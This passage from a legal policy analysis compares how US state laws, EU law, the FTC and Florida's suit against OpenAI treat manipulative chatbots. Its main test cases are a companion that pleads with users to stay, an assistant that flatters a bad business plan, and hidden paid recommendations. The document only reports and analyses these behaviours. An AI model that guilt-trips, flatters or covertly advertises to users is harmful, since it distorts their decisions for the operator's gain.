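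These details are not final. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final rules only shortly before they take effect on 1 January, and asked for a delay of at least twelve months or a grace period. The department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber objected that this promise does not bind the department later. The complaint about timing is fair, because an operator cannot build a testing programme in a few weeks from rules that are still changing, though it can begin with the behaviours listed in the August draft.

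### Connecticut's capability test and China's duty to intervene

Connecticut's SB 5 instead tests whether a chatbot is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. An operator can defend itself under Colorado's rule by showing that it took sensible precautions, but under Connecticut's test those precautions matter only if they change what the chatbot can foreseeably do. Because a language model can produce almost any sentence if a user tries hard enough, a court would have to decide how much "foreseeably" narrows the test. Connecticut also requires operators to prevent chatbots from generating content that encourages self-harm, and it extends some of its self-harm protections to violence against others, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

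China's internet regulator took a different approach in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services, which would require operators to watch for signs that a user is becoming dependent and to intervene. Testing before release can show that a companion chatbot pleads with users in one conversation out of fifty, but it cannot detect that a particular user has stopped seeing her friends, as monitoring could. Monitoring reduces privacy, however, because the operator has to analyse intimate conversations to judge the user's state of mind. A less scrupulous company could use the same analysis to identify the users who are easiest to keep online.

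### How the duties apply to the three test cases

Suppose the user who says goodnight is 16. Colorado's draft describes the companion's plea almost word for word, and California's list covers it as both discouraging breaks and claiming emotion. In both states the operator would have to test for such pleas and reduce them, but a single plea that got past good safeguards would probably not be a violation. California's time limits also make pleading less useful to the operator, because the session ends after an hour whatever the companion says. If the user is 30, neither state requires measures against the plea, unless a California operator has chosen to treat all its users as children. China's approach would matter more to her, because an operator would have to respond if she became dependent.

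California's law is better designed for a 17-year-old who wants to put her savings into a food stall than New York's unconditional ban on flattery, because it requires operators only to take reasonable measures against disproportionate praise. The risk assessment also covers financial harm, so an operator should test whether its assistant praises bad plans involving money. California's requirements apply only if the assistant meets the definition of a companion chatbot, which its operator may well dispute. Colorado's duty concerns emotional dependence and would rarely apply to business advice. Colorado's draft rules mention sycophancy only as one factor in deciding whether a product is designed to simulate companionship.

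Of these states, only California has a law that clearly bears on the running shoes. Operators must label any advertising they show to a child and may not target it using personal information from the conversation. They must also take reasonable measures against advertising in the chat that breaks these rules, except for recommendations that the user "explicitly requests". A 14-year-old who asks which shoes suit a bad knee has requested a recommendation. The labelling rule has no such exception, so the operator should still have to disclose the payment if a court accepts that a paid recommendation is advertising. The operator would probably argue that it is not, and the legislature could settle the point by defining paid recommendations as advertising.

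### Whether process duties produce only paperwork

Parents in Colorado see "reasonable measures" as a loophole. Lori Schott, whose daughter died by suicide after becoming addicted to social media, said the wording gave large technology companies "a get-out-of-jail card" (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). She and other parents believe that companies will decide for themselves what is reasonable and what is "technically feasible", the act's standard for preventing sexual content. They also distrust how such laws are written. Google helped shape Colorado's bill, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

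The bill's sponsors answered that the language mirrors the duties of landlords and of companies that hold consumer data. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because courts have had generations to work out what a reasonable landlord does and have barely begun to do the same for chatbots. Weiser's draft rules are a better answer, because under them a company could not simply declare safety infeasible and carry on. In judging feasibility, the department would consider whether other companies already use a safeguard, and whether the operator could have substantially changed the service or not released it.

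Businesses, by contrast, object that there is too much paperwork. The law firm Seyfarth warned that Colorado's proposed rules may demand "significantly more compliance infrastructure" than the statutes suggest, and Crenshaw complained that the state had not estimated the cost. To reduce duplication, California accepts a risk assessment or audit prepared for another law if its scope is similar enough, and Colorado's draft rules do the same for annual reports.

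A more serious worry is that an operator could complete every document and still sell a companion that pleads with children. California's auditor mainly checks whether the operator has policies and follows them, and those policies can be weak. The public sees only a high-level summary, while the attorney general receives a fuller one and can demand the whole report for cause, but must keep it confidential. In Colorado, someone at the state has to read the annual reports, but *HB 26-1263* (2026), the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's fiscal note on the enacted act, projects only a "minimal" workload for the state.

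Supporters can reply that records make it harder for a company to deny later what it knew. If an operator released a companion chatbot after tests showed that it used guilt to keep teenagers talking, the operator's own files would contain those results. California requires operators to keep audit reports for as long as the chatbot is in use plus five years. Under Colorado's draft, the department could demand the records behind an annual report, and the operator would have 30 days to produce them. The records also give engineers who want to fix a problem evidence to show their managers.

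That reply is strongest when the law names behaviours to test for, as California's and Colorado's do, because an operator then has less freedom to choose easy questions. It is weaker when the law lets the operator describe its methods without giving results. Colorado's draft requires figures on crisis referrals, including the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that were accurate, but for emotional dependence it requires a general description of the operator's methods. Lawmakers could require operators to publish how often their chatbots plead with children to stay, before and after each major update. This would extend the public reporting that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants for child safety to cover manipulation.

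## The case for a general ban on manipulation, as in the European Union

New York's list does not protect a 30-year-old whose AI companion begs her to stay online, and the duties in California and Colorado give her little protection, because legislators wrote those laws for children. European Union law protects adults as well. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive each contain a broad ban that could apply to a manipulative assistant. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a fourth ban, in the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, still have to negotiate the text before it can become law.

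A general ban is hard to evade because whether a practice is banned depends on how it affects people's decisions. Suppose a law forbids AI companions to express sadness when a user leaves. An operator could instead have the character promise to reveal a secret, but only in the next ten minutes. That would comply with the law but may keep the user awake just as well. Under a general ban, a regulator would judge both tactics by their effect on the user's decisions. The regulator would apply the same test to the unprompted messages that Meta trained its chatbots to send.

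A general ban also holds an assistant to the same standard as any other seller. A shop employee who secretly takes commission on one brand of running shoe misleads the customer, and there is no obvious reason to be more lenient with software that does the same job. Legislators also don't need to define a companion chatbot, so they avoid New York's argument over homework tools. A reading tutor that praises a correct answer is unlikely to break the ban, because it doesn't distort anyone's decision.

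The price is that somebody has to prove the distortion, and the four laws differ in how much proof they demand.

### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 to companies that supply AI systems in the EU or use them professionally. An authority has to establish all of the following:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
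2. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, the person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the next element can be met by an effect without an aim. The act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, say the harm need not be intended. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further and cover systems that learned to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback, even if no person wanted this. Sycophancy usually arises this way. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice could still read "purposefully" more strictly.

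Significant harm is probably the hardest element to prove. Under the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities can consider effects that build up over time. Half an hour of lost sleep would not be enough, but months of pleading by an app might be if they left a user isolated. An authority would still have to separate the effect of the pleading from the loneliness that led the user to the app.

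The threshold for the ban is high because Article 5 of the AI Act lists the few practices that the EU considers unacceptable in any AI system. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes a chatbot's obligations under the act as minimal unless it is explicitly manipulative. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, adds that legislators did not design the ban with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

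### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 does not require significant harm for a practice to be banned. It applies to every kind of trader that targets consumers in the EU, including those based elsewhere. In the memorandum that opens its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission calls the directive a "general safety net".

Under the directive's general clause, a practice is unfair if the trader falls short of the care that consumers can reasonably expect and the practice is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Misleading and aggressive practices have their own tests. A trader misleads by giving false information or by leaving out something the consumer needs to know, including the commercial purpose of a message. A trader acts aggressively by using harassment, coercion or undue influence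 that significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. Both kinds of practice must also be likely to lead the consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The directive also blacklists certain practices as unfair whatever their effect.

One entry on the blacklist resembles the companion's plea. A trader may not tell a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless she buys. The drafters presumably had doorstep salespeople in mind, but the entry shows that EU law already treats one kind of appeal to pity as unfair pressure. But it applies only to buying, and a companion that says it will be lonely is not selling anything at that moment.

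The directive mostly does not require intent. In 2013 the Court of Justice considered a travel agency that had advertised certain hotels as bookable only through itself. The hotels had promised this by contract, then broken the promise without the agency's knowledge. The court held that the advertising could still be misleading, however careful the agency had been. By the same logic, an operator could not excuse a false statement about its subscription by saying that the model had made it up.

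Whether the directive covers a chatbot's plea to keep talking at bedtime depends on what counts as a transactional decision. A purchase does. The Commission's 2021 guidance extended the idea to continuing to use a service, but guidance can be challenged in court. As Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the Digital Fairness Act would put this reading into law. For companion chatbots, this may be the most important definition in the proposal, because these products earn money from attention long before the user buys anything.

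### Why the Digital Services Act covers few assistants

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids companies to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It seems at first like the ideal rule, because it applies even when users suffer no harm and buy nothing.

But Article 25 binds only online platforms, services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant is not disseminated to the public. A companion app with a public gallery of user-made characters might qualify as a platform because of the gallery, but a regulator would then have to argue that the private chats belong to the same service.

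Article 25 also excludes any practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection regulation already covers. Most manipulation of consumers by companies is a commercial practice, so the exclusion removes much of what the ban appears to prohibit. In the case of the pleading companion, arguing that staying online is a transactional decision weakens the argument that Article 25 applies, because it suggests that the Directive already covers the pleading.

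The Digital Services Act imposes heavier duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them as very large. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120 million in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission has examined whether to designate it. A designated company must assess and reduce serious risks, including those to users' mental wellbeing. This is a process duty, like California's. Article 25 applies only to platforms, so designation as a search engine does not trigger it.

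### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The proposal would repeal the 2005 directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation, which applies in all 27 member states without national laws to implement it. It would also add a chapter on digital fairness. Any breach of that chapter would automatically be an unfair practice, so an authority would not have to prove separately that the breach distorted a consumer's behaviour.

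Under the general ban in Article 10, no trader may design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the wording follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface, whatever its business model. Likely manipulation is enough to breach the ban, even without significant harm.

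A regulator would have a reasonable case that a sentence written by a model is part of an "interface" if it relied on the definition in the Digital Services Act, which covers any software, including apps. To "operate" an interface also suggests more than laying out its buttons. An operator would probably argue that the sentence is content instead. Parliament could remove the doubt by mentioning generated conversation in the text.

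The proposal also extends the blacklist to 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. These patterns include giving the impression that goods are scarce and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also mentions fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. An AI companion that begs a user twice to stay after she says she is going to bed is trying to reverse her decision. If the final wording covers decisions to leave as well as decisions about purchases, the second plea could be unlawful without further proof.

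The Commission could add dark patterns to the blacklist by a delegated act, which amends the details of a law without a full legislative process. This partly answers the complaint that lists go out of date. If investigators found that AI companions were keeping users online with secrets that expire in ten minutes, the Commission could add that practice to the list. The EU treaties limit this power by reserving the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council, and a commentary on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts disputes over which elements are essential. Article 29 would also forbid any conduct that undermines compliance with the new chapter, so an operator would gain little by disguising a banned practice.

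#### Addictive features and the off switch

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions". A draft leaked two days before publication included AI systems that prolong use by simulating personal relationships, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). Traders could keep such features but would have to let consumers turn them off.

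It is less clear what an off switch would do for a companion chatbot than for autoplay, because the simulated relationship is the product. An operator might offer a setting that stops the chatbot from pleading at the end of a conversation, or one that makes the character generally less affectionate. Depending on what the final text requires, users could get a useful control or only a choice between the full companion and nothing.

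#### Assistants that buy things

Article 26 concerns software that can conclude contracts for a consumer, such as an assistant that orders the running shoes as well as recommending them. When the consumer first uses the software, she must choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a certain price), or none. She can change this setting at any time.

If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the assistant must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has told it to buy without asking. The law firm William Fry compares this to the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes a client (*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, Legal 500, 2026). An assistant funded by commissions would therefore have to ask before each purchase, unlike one funded by subscriptions.

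That gives operators a commercial reason to avoid hidden payments, which a labelling rule alone would not do. The protection may weaken if most proposals involve a payment, because people who see the same question every day tend to say yes without reading it. Article 26 also excludes financial services, where bad advice can cost people far more than an ordinary purchase.

### The EU KIDS Act and general chatbots

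The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, is also not yet law. It would require providers of AI companions that minors can access to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh reports that the same obligation would apply to "general conversational chatbots", so it could cover ChatGPT as well as Replika.

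This is a general standard limited to one type of product and one group of users. Unlike New York's list, it would let a chatbot express an opinion or remember that a pupil is dyslexic, as long as this is unlikely to make the pupil dependent. The provider would have to judge that likelihood in advance, and Roeingh asks how anyone can test for a harm that may appear only after months of use.

The proposed KIDS Act would ban for children the same addictive features that the proposed Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch off, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*. Where the rules overlap, the KIDS Act and the Digital Services Act would take precedence over the Digital Fairness Act, according to Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two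 proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

### The three test cases under the four laws

The table assumes that all three users are adults and that Parliament and the Council adopt the Digital Fairness Act as proposed.

| Law | Companion pleads at bedtime | Assistant praises the restaurant plan | Assistant hides a paid recommendation |
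|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Covered only if significant harm is likely, such as severe dependency | Possibly covered, if the praise counts as a manipulative technique and changed the decision | Deceptive, but a pair of shoes rarely causes significant harm |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Usually not covered, because a private chat is not a platform | Not covered, for the same reason | Not covered; consumer law applies instead |
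| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Arguably aggressive, if staying online is a transactional decision | Probably not covered, because the praise is not about the operator's product | Covered as a misleading omission |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Probably covered by Article 10; Article 17 may also require an off switch | Doubtful | Covered; an assistant that can also buy the shoes must disclose the payment and ask first |

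Hidden advertising, which none of New York's twelve categories covers, is the easiest case to prove in Europe. An authority would only have to show that the operator concealed the payment and that an average consumer might have chosen differently had she known about it. Consumer lawyers have dealt with disguised advertising for decades and can apply that experience without having to determine a language model's intent.

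The plea could fall under several rules. An authority might treat it as an aggressive practice, a manipulative interface or an addictive feature without a proper off switch, and in a severe case it might apply the AI Act. This overlap gives enforcers other ways to act if a court rejects one argument. It also makes compliance harder for honest operators, who must satisfy tests with similar wording but different thresholds.

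The restaurant plan involves the largest loss, but the law protects against it least. Consumer law mainly covers what a trader does to sell or supply its own product, and the operator earns nothing from the restaurant. The man may not count as a consumer, because EU law reserves that term for people acting outside their trade or business, and planning a restaurant looks like business. Article 10 might apply if "economic behaviour" includes investing one's savings, but his status as a consumer would again be in doubt.

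A regulator would do better to treat the flattery as a way of keeping customers. If an operator's experiments showed that users renewed their subscriptions more often when the assistant agreed with them, the flattery would affect a transactional decision about the operator's own product. The case would then concern all the flattered subscribers. The man's lost savings would only illustrate the harm, and the case would not get his money back.

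### The dispute over the off switch

Critics of the Digital Fairness Act mostly want it to be stricter about addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to keep them online. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat in the European Parliament, wants the features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the act for the Greens, predicts another "stupid cookie banner", meaning that users will have to click through a list of features before they can use an app. She also points out that technology companies had asked for exactly this approach.

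Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, replied that addictive design can harm adults too, but that many of them like the features. Her examples were streaks in exercise and language apps, which count how many days in a row someone has practised. She thinks adults should have the choice and that the switch must be "very visible". The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because the change might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

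Virkkunen's argument is convincing for streaks. A person who wants to learn Spanish may welcome a little pressure to practise, and the streak serves her goal. The argument is much less convincing for a companion that begs a tired user to stay, because the user has just said she wants to leave. A user who is already attached may also be the least likely to look for the switch.

There is little evidence on what people want. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are rarely typical users. Still, it suggests that people who worry about addictive design would not be satisfied with a setting that lets them turn such features off.

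Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that an operator could claim a feature covered by Article 17 is acceptable because it has an off switch, even though the feature might already be unlawful under Article 10 or the general clause. The legislature could prevent this by stating that a switch is no defence to manipulation. For companion chatbots, that statement might matter more than the design of the switch.

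### Whether the wording is clear enough to work

Before the Commission published its proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) called for an ambitious law in *Digital Fairness Act*. They argued that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, and that companies have structural advantages over their users in power and information. If they are right, an authority that removes one trick at a time will always be behind, because companies still have an incentive to invent the next one. In their full brief, published by the DSA Observatory (2026), they asked for a blacklist of unacceptable designs, both addictive and deceptive. The Commission proposed a blacklist for deceptive designs but chose the off switch for addictive ones.

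Sibony and colleagues welcome many of the ideas in the proposal but question its scope and coherence. They call the act's title a misnomer because it would also govern unfair practices in physical shops. They also want the Commission to be able to update the entire blacklist, not just the digital part. Neither complaint affects assistants much, since the digital rules are the ones that matter for them.

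The overlap with other laws is a bigger problem. The first impression of Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law at the University of Osnabrück, is that the new rules fit well into the existing framework and fill gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Domínguez de Olazábal finds it unclear how these laws relate. Busch's view is most persuasive on shopping agents, for which the older laws had no specific rule. The Commission's impact assessment relied on his work on that subject. His view is less persuasive on the pleading companion, because four or five provisions might apply to it.

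Europe's experience is the main reason to doubt that a general ban is enough. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive design, yet the practices spread anyway because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments each time. The Commission reviewed its consumer laws between 2022 and 2024. In its memorandum, it credited principle-based laws with giving businesses the certainty they needed, but also reported gaps and legal uncertainty. RPC's *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act* says the same review found that such laws were enforced unevenly across member states, and puts the financial harm to consumers from the shortcomings at €7.9 billion a year or more. The estimate covers digital markets in general, so it does not show how much of the harm comes from chatbots.

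The Commission proposes to keep the general ban and add a list of named practices. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* supports the proposal because it sets clearer limits. An authority could act quickly against a listed practice and would have to make the slower argument that a practice is manipulative only for new ones. However, the ten listed dark patterns come mostly from shops and apps with buttons. Until the list includes conversational tactics, such as making users feel guilty for ending a chat, authorities will have to make the slower argument in most cases about what an assistant writes.

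The act must still be negotiated, and operators would then have twelve months to comply after it enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this short for a law that affects almost every consumer website and app. The rules may not bind everyone in full until 2030. Until the act applies, European authorities will have to use the AI Act, which has a demanding test of harm, and a consumer directive written long before AI assistants were sold.

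## The case for relying on existing law, liability and voluntary measures

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act is much older than the European directive and broadly forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The states have similar statutes. Opponents of new design rules see the age of these laws as an advantage, because courts have had decades to work out what they mean.

Opponents of design requirements disagree about what else is necessary. Some think consumer protection law already forbids the manipulation that matters. Some would leave design to the companies and make them pay when a product injures someone. Others prefer disclosure, parental controls and industry standards.

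### How consumer protection law applies to an assistant

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces section 5, treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their choices. It treats a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires intent to mislead or injure consumers.

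Neither test exempts software. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, writes in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "no law has an AI exemption". A regulator could therefore already sue an operator over a companion that invents feelings or an assistant that hides a payment. As with Europe's general bans, the regulator would not have to define a companion chatbot or check anyone's age.

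A law can apply to chatbots and still be insufficient. EPIC urges states to use their existing powers, but it has also helped write a model bill that would give them more.

### What the FTC has done about chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and Snap, to explain how their companion chatbots work, including how the companies make money from engagement and test for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Such studies can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

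Advocacy groups had already asked the FTC to act against Replika. Their January 2025 complaint accused the company of deceptive marketing and of designing its companions to make users emotionally dependent. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists the complaint among the main legal actions against companion apps, along with a €5 million privacy fine in Italy. But anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency does not have to open a case.

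The FTC has a stronger case when a company makes false claims about what it sells, because an investigator can compare the sales pitch with the product. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for deceiving customers about an AI marketing service, according to an FTC press release (2026). An AI companion's plea is part of the product, so the investigator has to show that the plea misleads or injures people.

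In July 2026 the FTC also used its authority over deception to propose a policy statement warning companies that "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, as Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reported. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the agency's request for public comment. The agency's stated concern was political bias, not companionship, but the proposal shows a weakness in relying on a broad old statute. The agency's leadership decides what counts as deception and can change its priorities without any change in the law.

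Congress can also punish an agency that stretches an old power. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television ads for sugary foods during children's programmes. The Washington Post's editorial board called the plan a step towards a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers. If the FTC used section 5 to regulate how warmly a chatbot may talk to teenagers, it could expect a similar reaction, whereas a new statute would at least give it clear permission.

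### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida has gone furthest in using existing law against an AI assistant. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. Much of the case concerns violence, suicide and inaccurate answers, but two of its arguments are about manipulation.

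The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI uses first-person pronouns and emotive language to falsely represent ChatGPT as having human characteristics. Florida's test for deception closely resembles the FTC's, so the state has to show that the representation is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to her detriment. That will be hard to show for pronouns, since "I found three options" probably misleads nobody, but it should be easier when a chatbot tells a user it missed them.

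The other argument concerns sycophancy. According to the Miami Herald, Florida alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and make people more likely to buy subscriptions. The allegation ties the flattery to OpenAI's sales, which is also the most promising approach under European consumer law. To prove it, the state would need internal documents or experiments showing that OpenAI knew agreement kept people talking.

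The possible penalties are large. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation per user for a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, although a court might count violations quite differently.

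So far the parties have argued mostly about procedure. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged and would also target the chatbot's first-person language. It would bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT altogether and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

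Florida is therefore asking a judge for design rules, some of them stricter than any in New York's law. New York dropped its own ban on first-person words after businesses objected. In Florida, the judge hears mainly from the state and OpenAI, so other businesses, such as makers of reading tutors, have little chance to object. An injunction would also bind only OpenAI, so a rival's assistant could keep prolonging conversations.

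Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to serve as a "playbook" for other plaintiffs and to show lawmakers which problems might deserve a statute. In September, Uthmeier called for a statute imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, News From The States reported. His proposal has little to do with manipulation, but it shows that the official making the most ambitious use of existing law does not consider that law sufficient.

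### Whether a chatbot is a product

An injured person can also sue for damages without a regulator's help. She can claim negligence, which requires proving that the company was careless, or strict product liability, which requires proving only that the product was defective and that the defect injured her. Florida's complaint uses two common tests of a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits.

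Strict liability applies only to products, and courts have traditionally not treated ideas or advice as products. A reader poisoned after following a mushroom guide generally cannot sue its publisher for selling a defective product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI made a similar argument when it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another federal judge had let product claims proceed in 2025 where they concerned the app's design.

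A companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay fits the idea of a defective product better than the mushroom guide does. The complaint would be that the company built software that guilt-trips users whenever they say goodbye, whatever its exact words. A single piece of bad advice looks more like the contents of a book.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from most liability for content that others provide. Because of it, a person defamed by a stranger on Facebook usually cannot sue Facebook.

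The immunity probably does not cover text that a model generates, because it excludes content that the company itself helped to create or develop, and an assistant's reply comes from the company's own system. Courts have not fully settled the question. An operator has a better argument for immunity when its assistant quotes a web page, or when another user wrote the instructions for a character. Even if that user wrote "you are a clingy girlfriend", however, the model generated the messages that kept someone awake at night.

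### The People-First Chatbot Bill

Three American groups, the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, want legislatures to settle whether chatbots are products. Their model text from January, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), declares that they are for liability purposes. It covers every chatbot and users of every age. In July, Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a People-First Chatbot Act in Congress.

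Under the model text, a provider is liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider "exercised all reasonable care", so precautions would reduce its liability only by preventing injuries. It is also liable if it never dealt with the user directly, so a developer could not avoid responsibility by renting its model to a small companion app.

Besides its liability provisions, the bill would require providers to assess their chatbots for risks every month, using measures that the attorney general sets. Providers would have to disclose that the chatbot is a machine before its first reply, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks. They could not profile a user's personality beyond what she had expressly requested, which would limit an app's ability to learn what keeps her using it.

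Under the bill, users could sue for $5,000 for each breach of the privacy rules without proving any loss. For breaches of the disclosure rules, they could recover $5,000 in total, or their actual damages if higher. The bill sets no such fixed sum for manipulation, so a user whose AI companion had pleaded with her would have to prove an injury.

### Undisclosed advertising in answers

Existing law is strongest on hidden advertising. The FTC already requires influencers to disclose payments and has told search engines to separate paid results from ordinary ones with labels and shading or borders. An undisclosed paid recommendation in a chat is misleading in the same way, because the user takes it for the assistant's honest answer.

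None of the large companies openly sells hidden recommendations. When OpenAI announced tests of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the assistant writes. Anthropic promised the following month to keep Claude free of ads and paid product placement. Google and Microsoft have put labelled ads in their AI search answers. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads to show them, a practice that Winters and colleagues want to prohibit.

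The law against hidden payments is clear, but the company holds the evidence of a violation. A user can check whether an ad has a label, but only someone with access to the system's instructions and training could check whether payment influenced the unlabelled answer above it.

The People-First bill would go further than requiring a label. It would forbid providers from processing a user's chat, defined to include her questions, to decide what to advertise to her. An assistant that used the question "which shoes suit a bad knee?" to choose a sponsor's brand would break that rule even if it disclosed the payment. The ban would remove the temptation to favour sponsors, but it would also rule out honestly labelled ads that match the conversation, and free assistants may need that income.

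### Parental controls and industry standards

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts some new law but opposes most rules about how a chatbot may talk. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) recommends mandatory disclosure of paid content, crisis referrals for suicidal children and a setting on each device that identifies child users to apps. The paper opposes bans on sycophancy, fixed time limits, broad duties of care and age checks for everyone. It deals only with children and makes no general recommendation for adults.

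ITIF mainly argues that families differ. A virtual reward may help one child study and keep another up at night, and a parent can judge which better than a legislator can. It therefore wants companies to offer controls over time, rewards and even sycophantic language. It also fears that a vague duty to prevent harm would lead companies to block useful conversations about mental health or sexuality to avoid being sued.

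ITIF prefers parental controls to Colorado's ban on unpredictable rewards. Like Virkkunen's defence of the off switch in Europe, this argument suits streaks better than a companion that turns "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a child fails to log in, which ITIF itself gives as a harmful use of such features. Few parents would knowingly leave that behaviour on, but a setting mainly helps the families who find it. ITIF points out that most users click through warning labels without reading them, and many parents may do the same with a page of settings.

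ITIF objects that nobody can define sycophancy, since what one user considers polite another considers flattery. It cites a study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that a ban would take away something people want. The finding supports the case for a ban at least as well, because if people prefer assistants that give them worse advice, competition will reward flattery.

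The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, takes a position between ITIF's and New York's. EFF's *Digital Fairness in the EU* asks for explicit bans on interfaces that distort users' choices in commercial settings, "without resorting to design mandates". Under that approach, a law could prohibit operators from obstructing users who try to leave, but it could not require a timer or a particular menu. EFF also opposes mandatory age verification and wants limits on profiling and surveillance advertising so that companies gain less from manipulating people.

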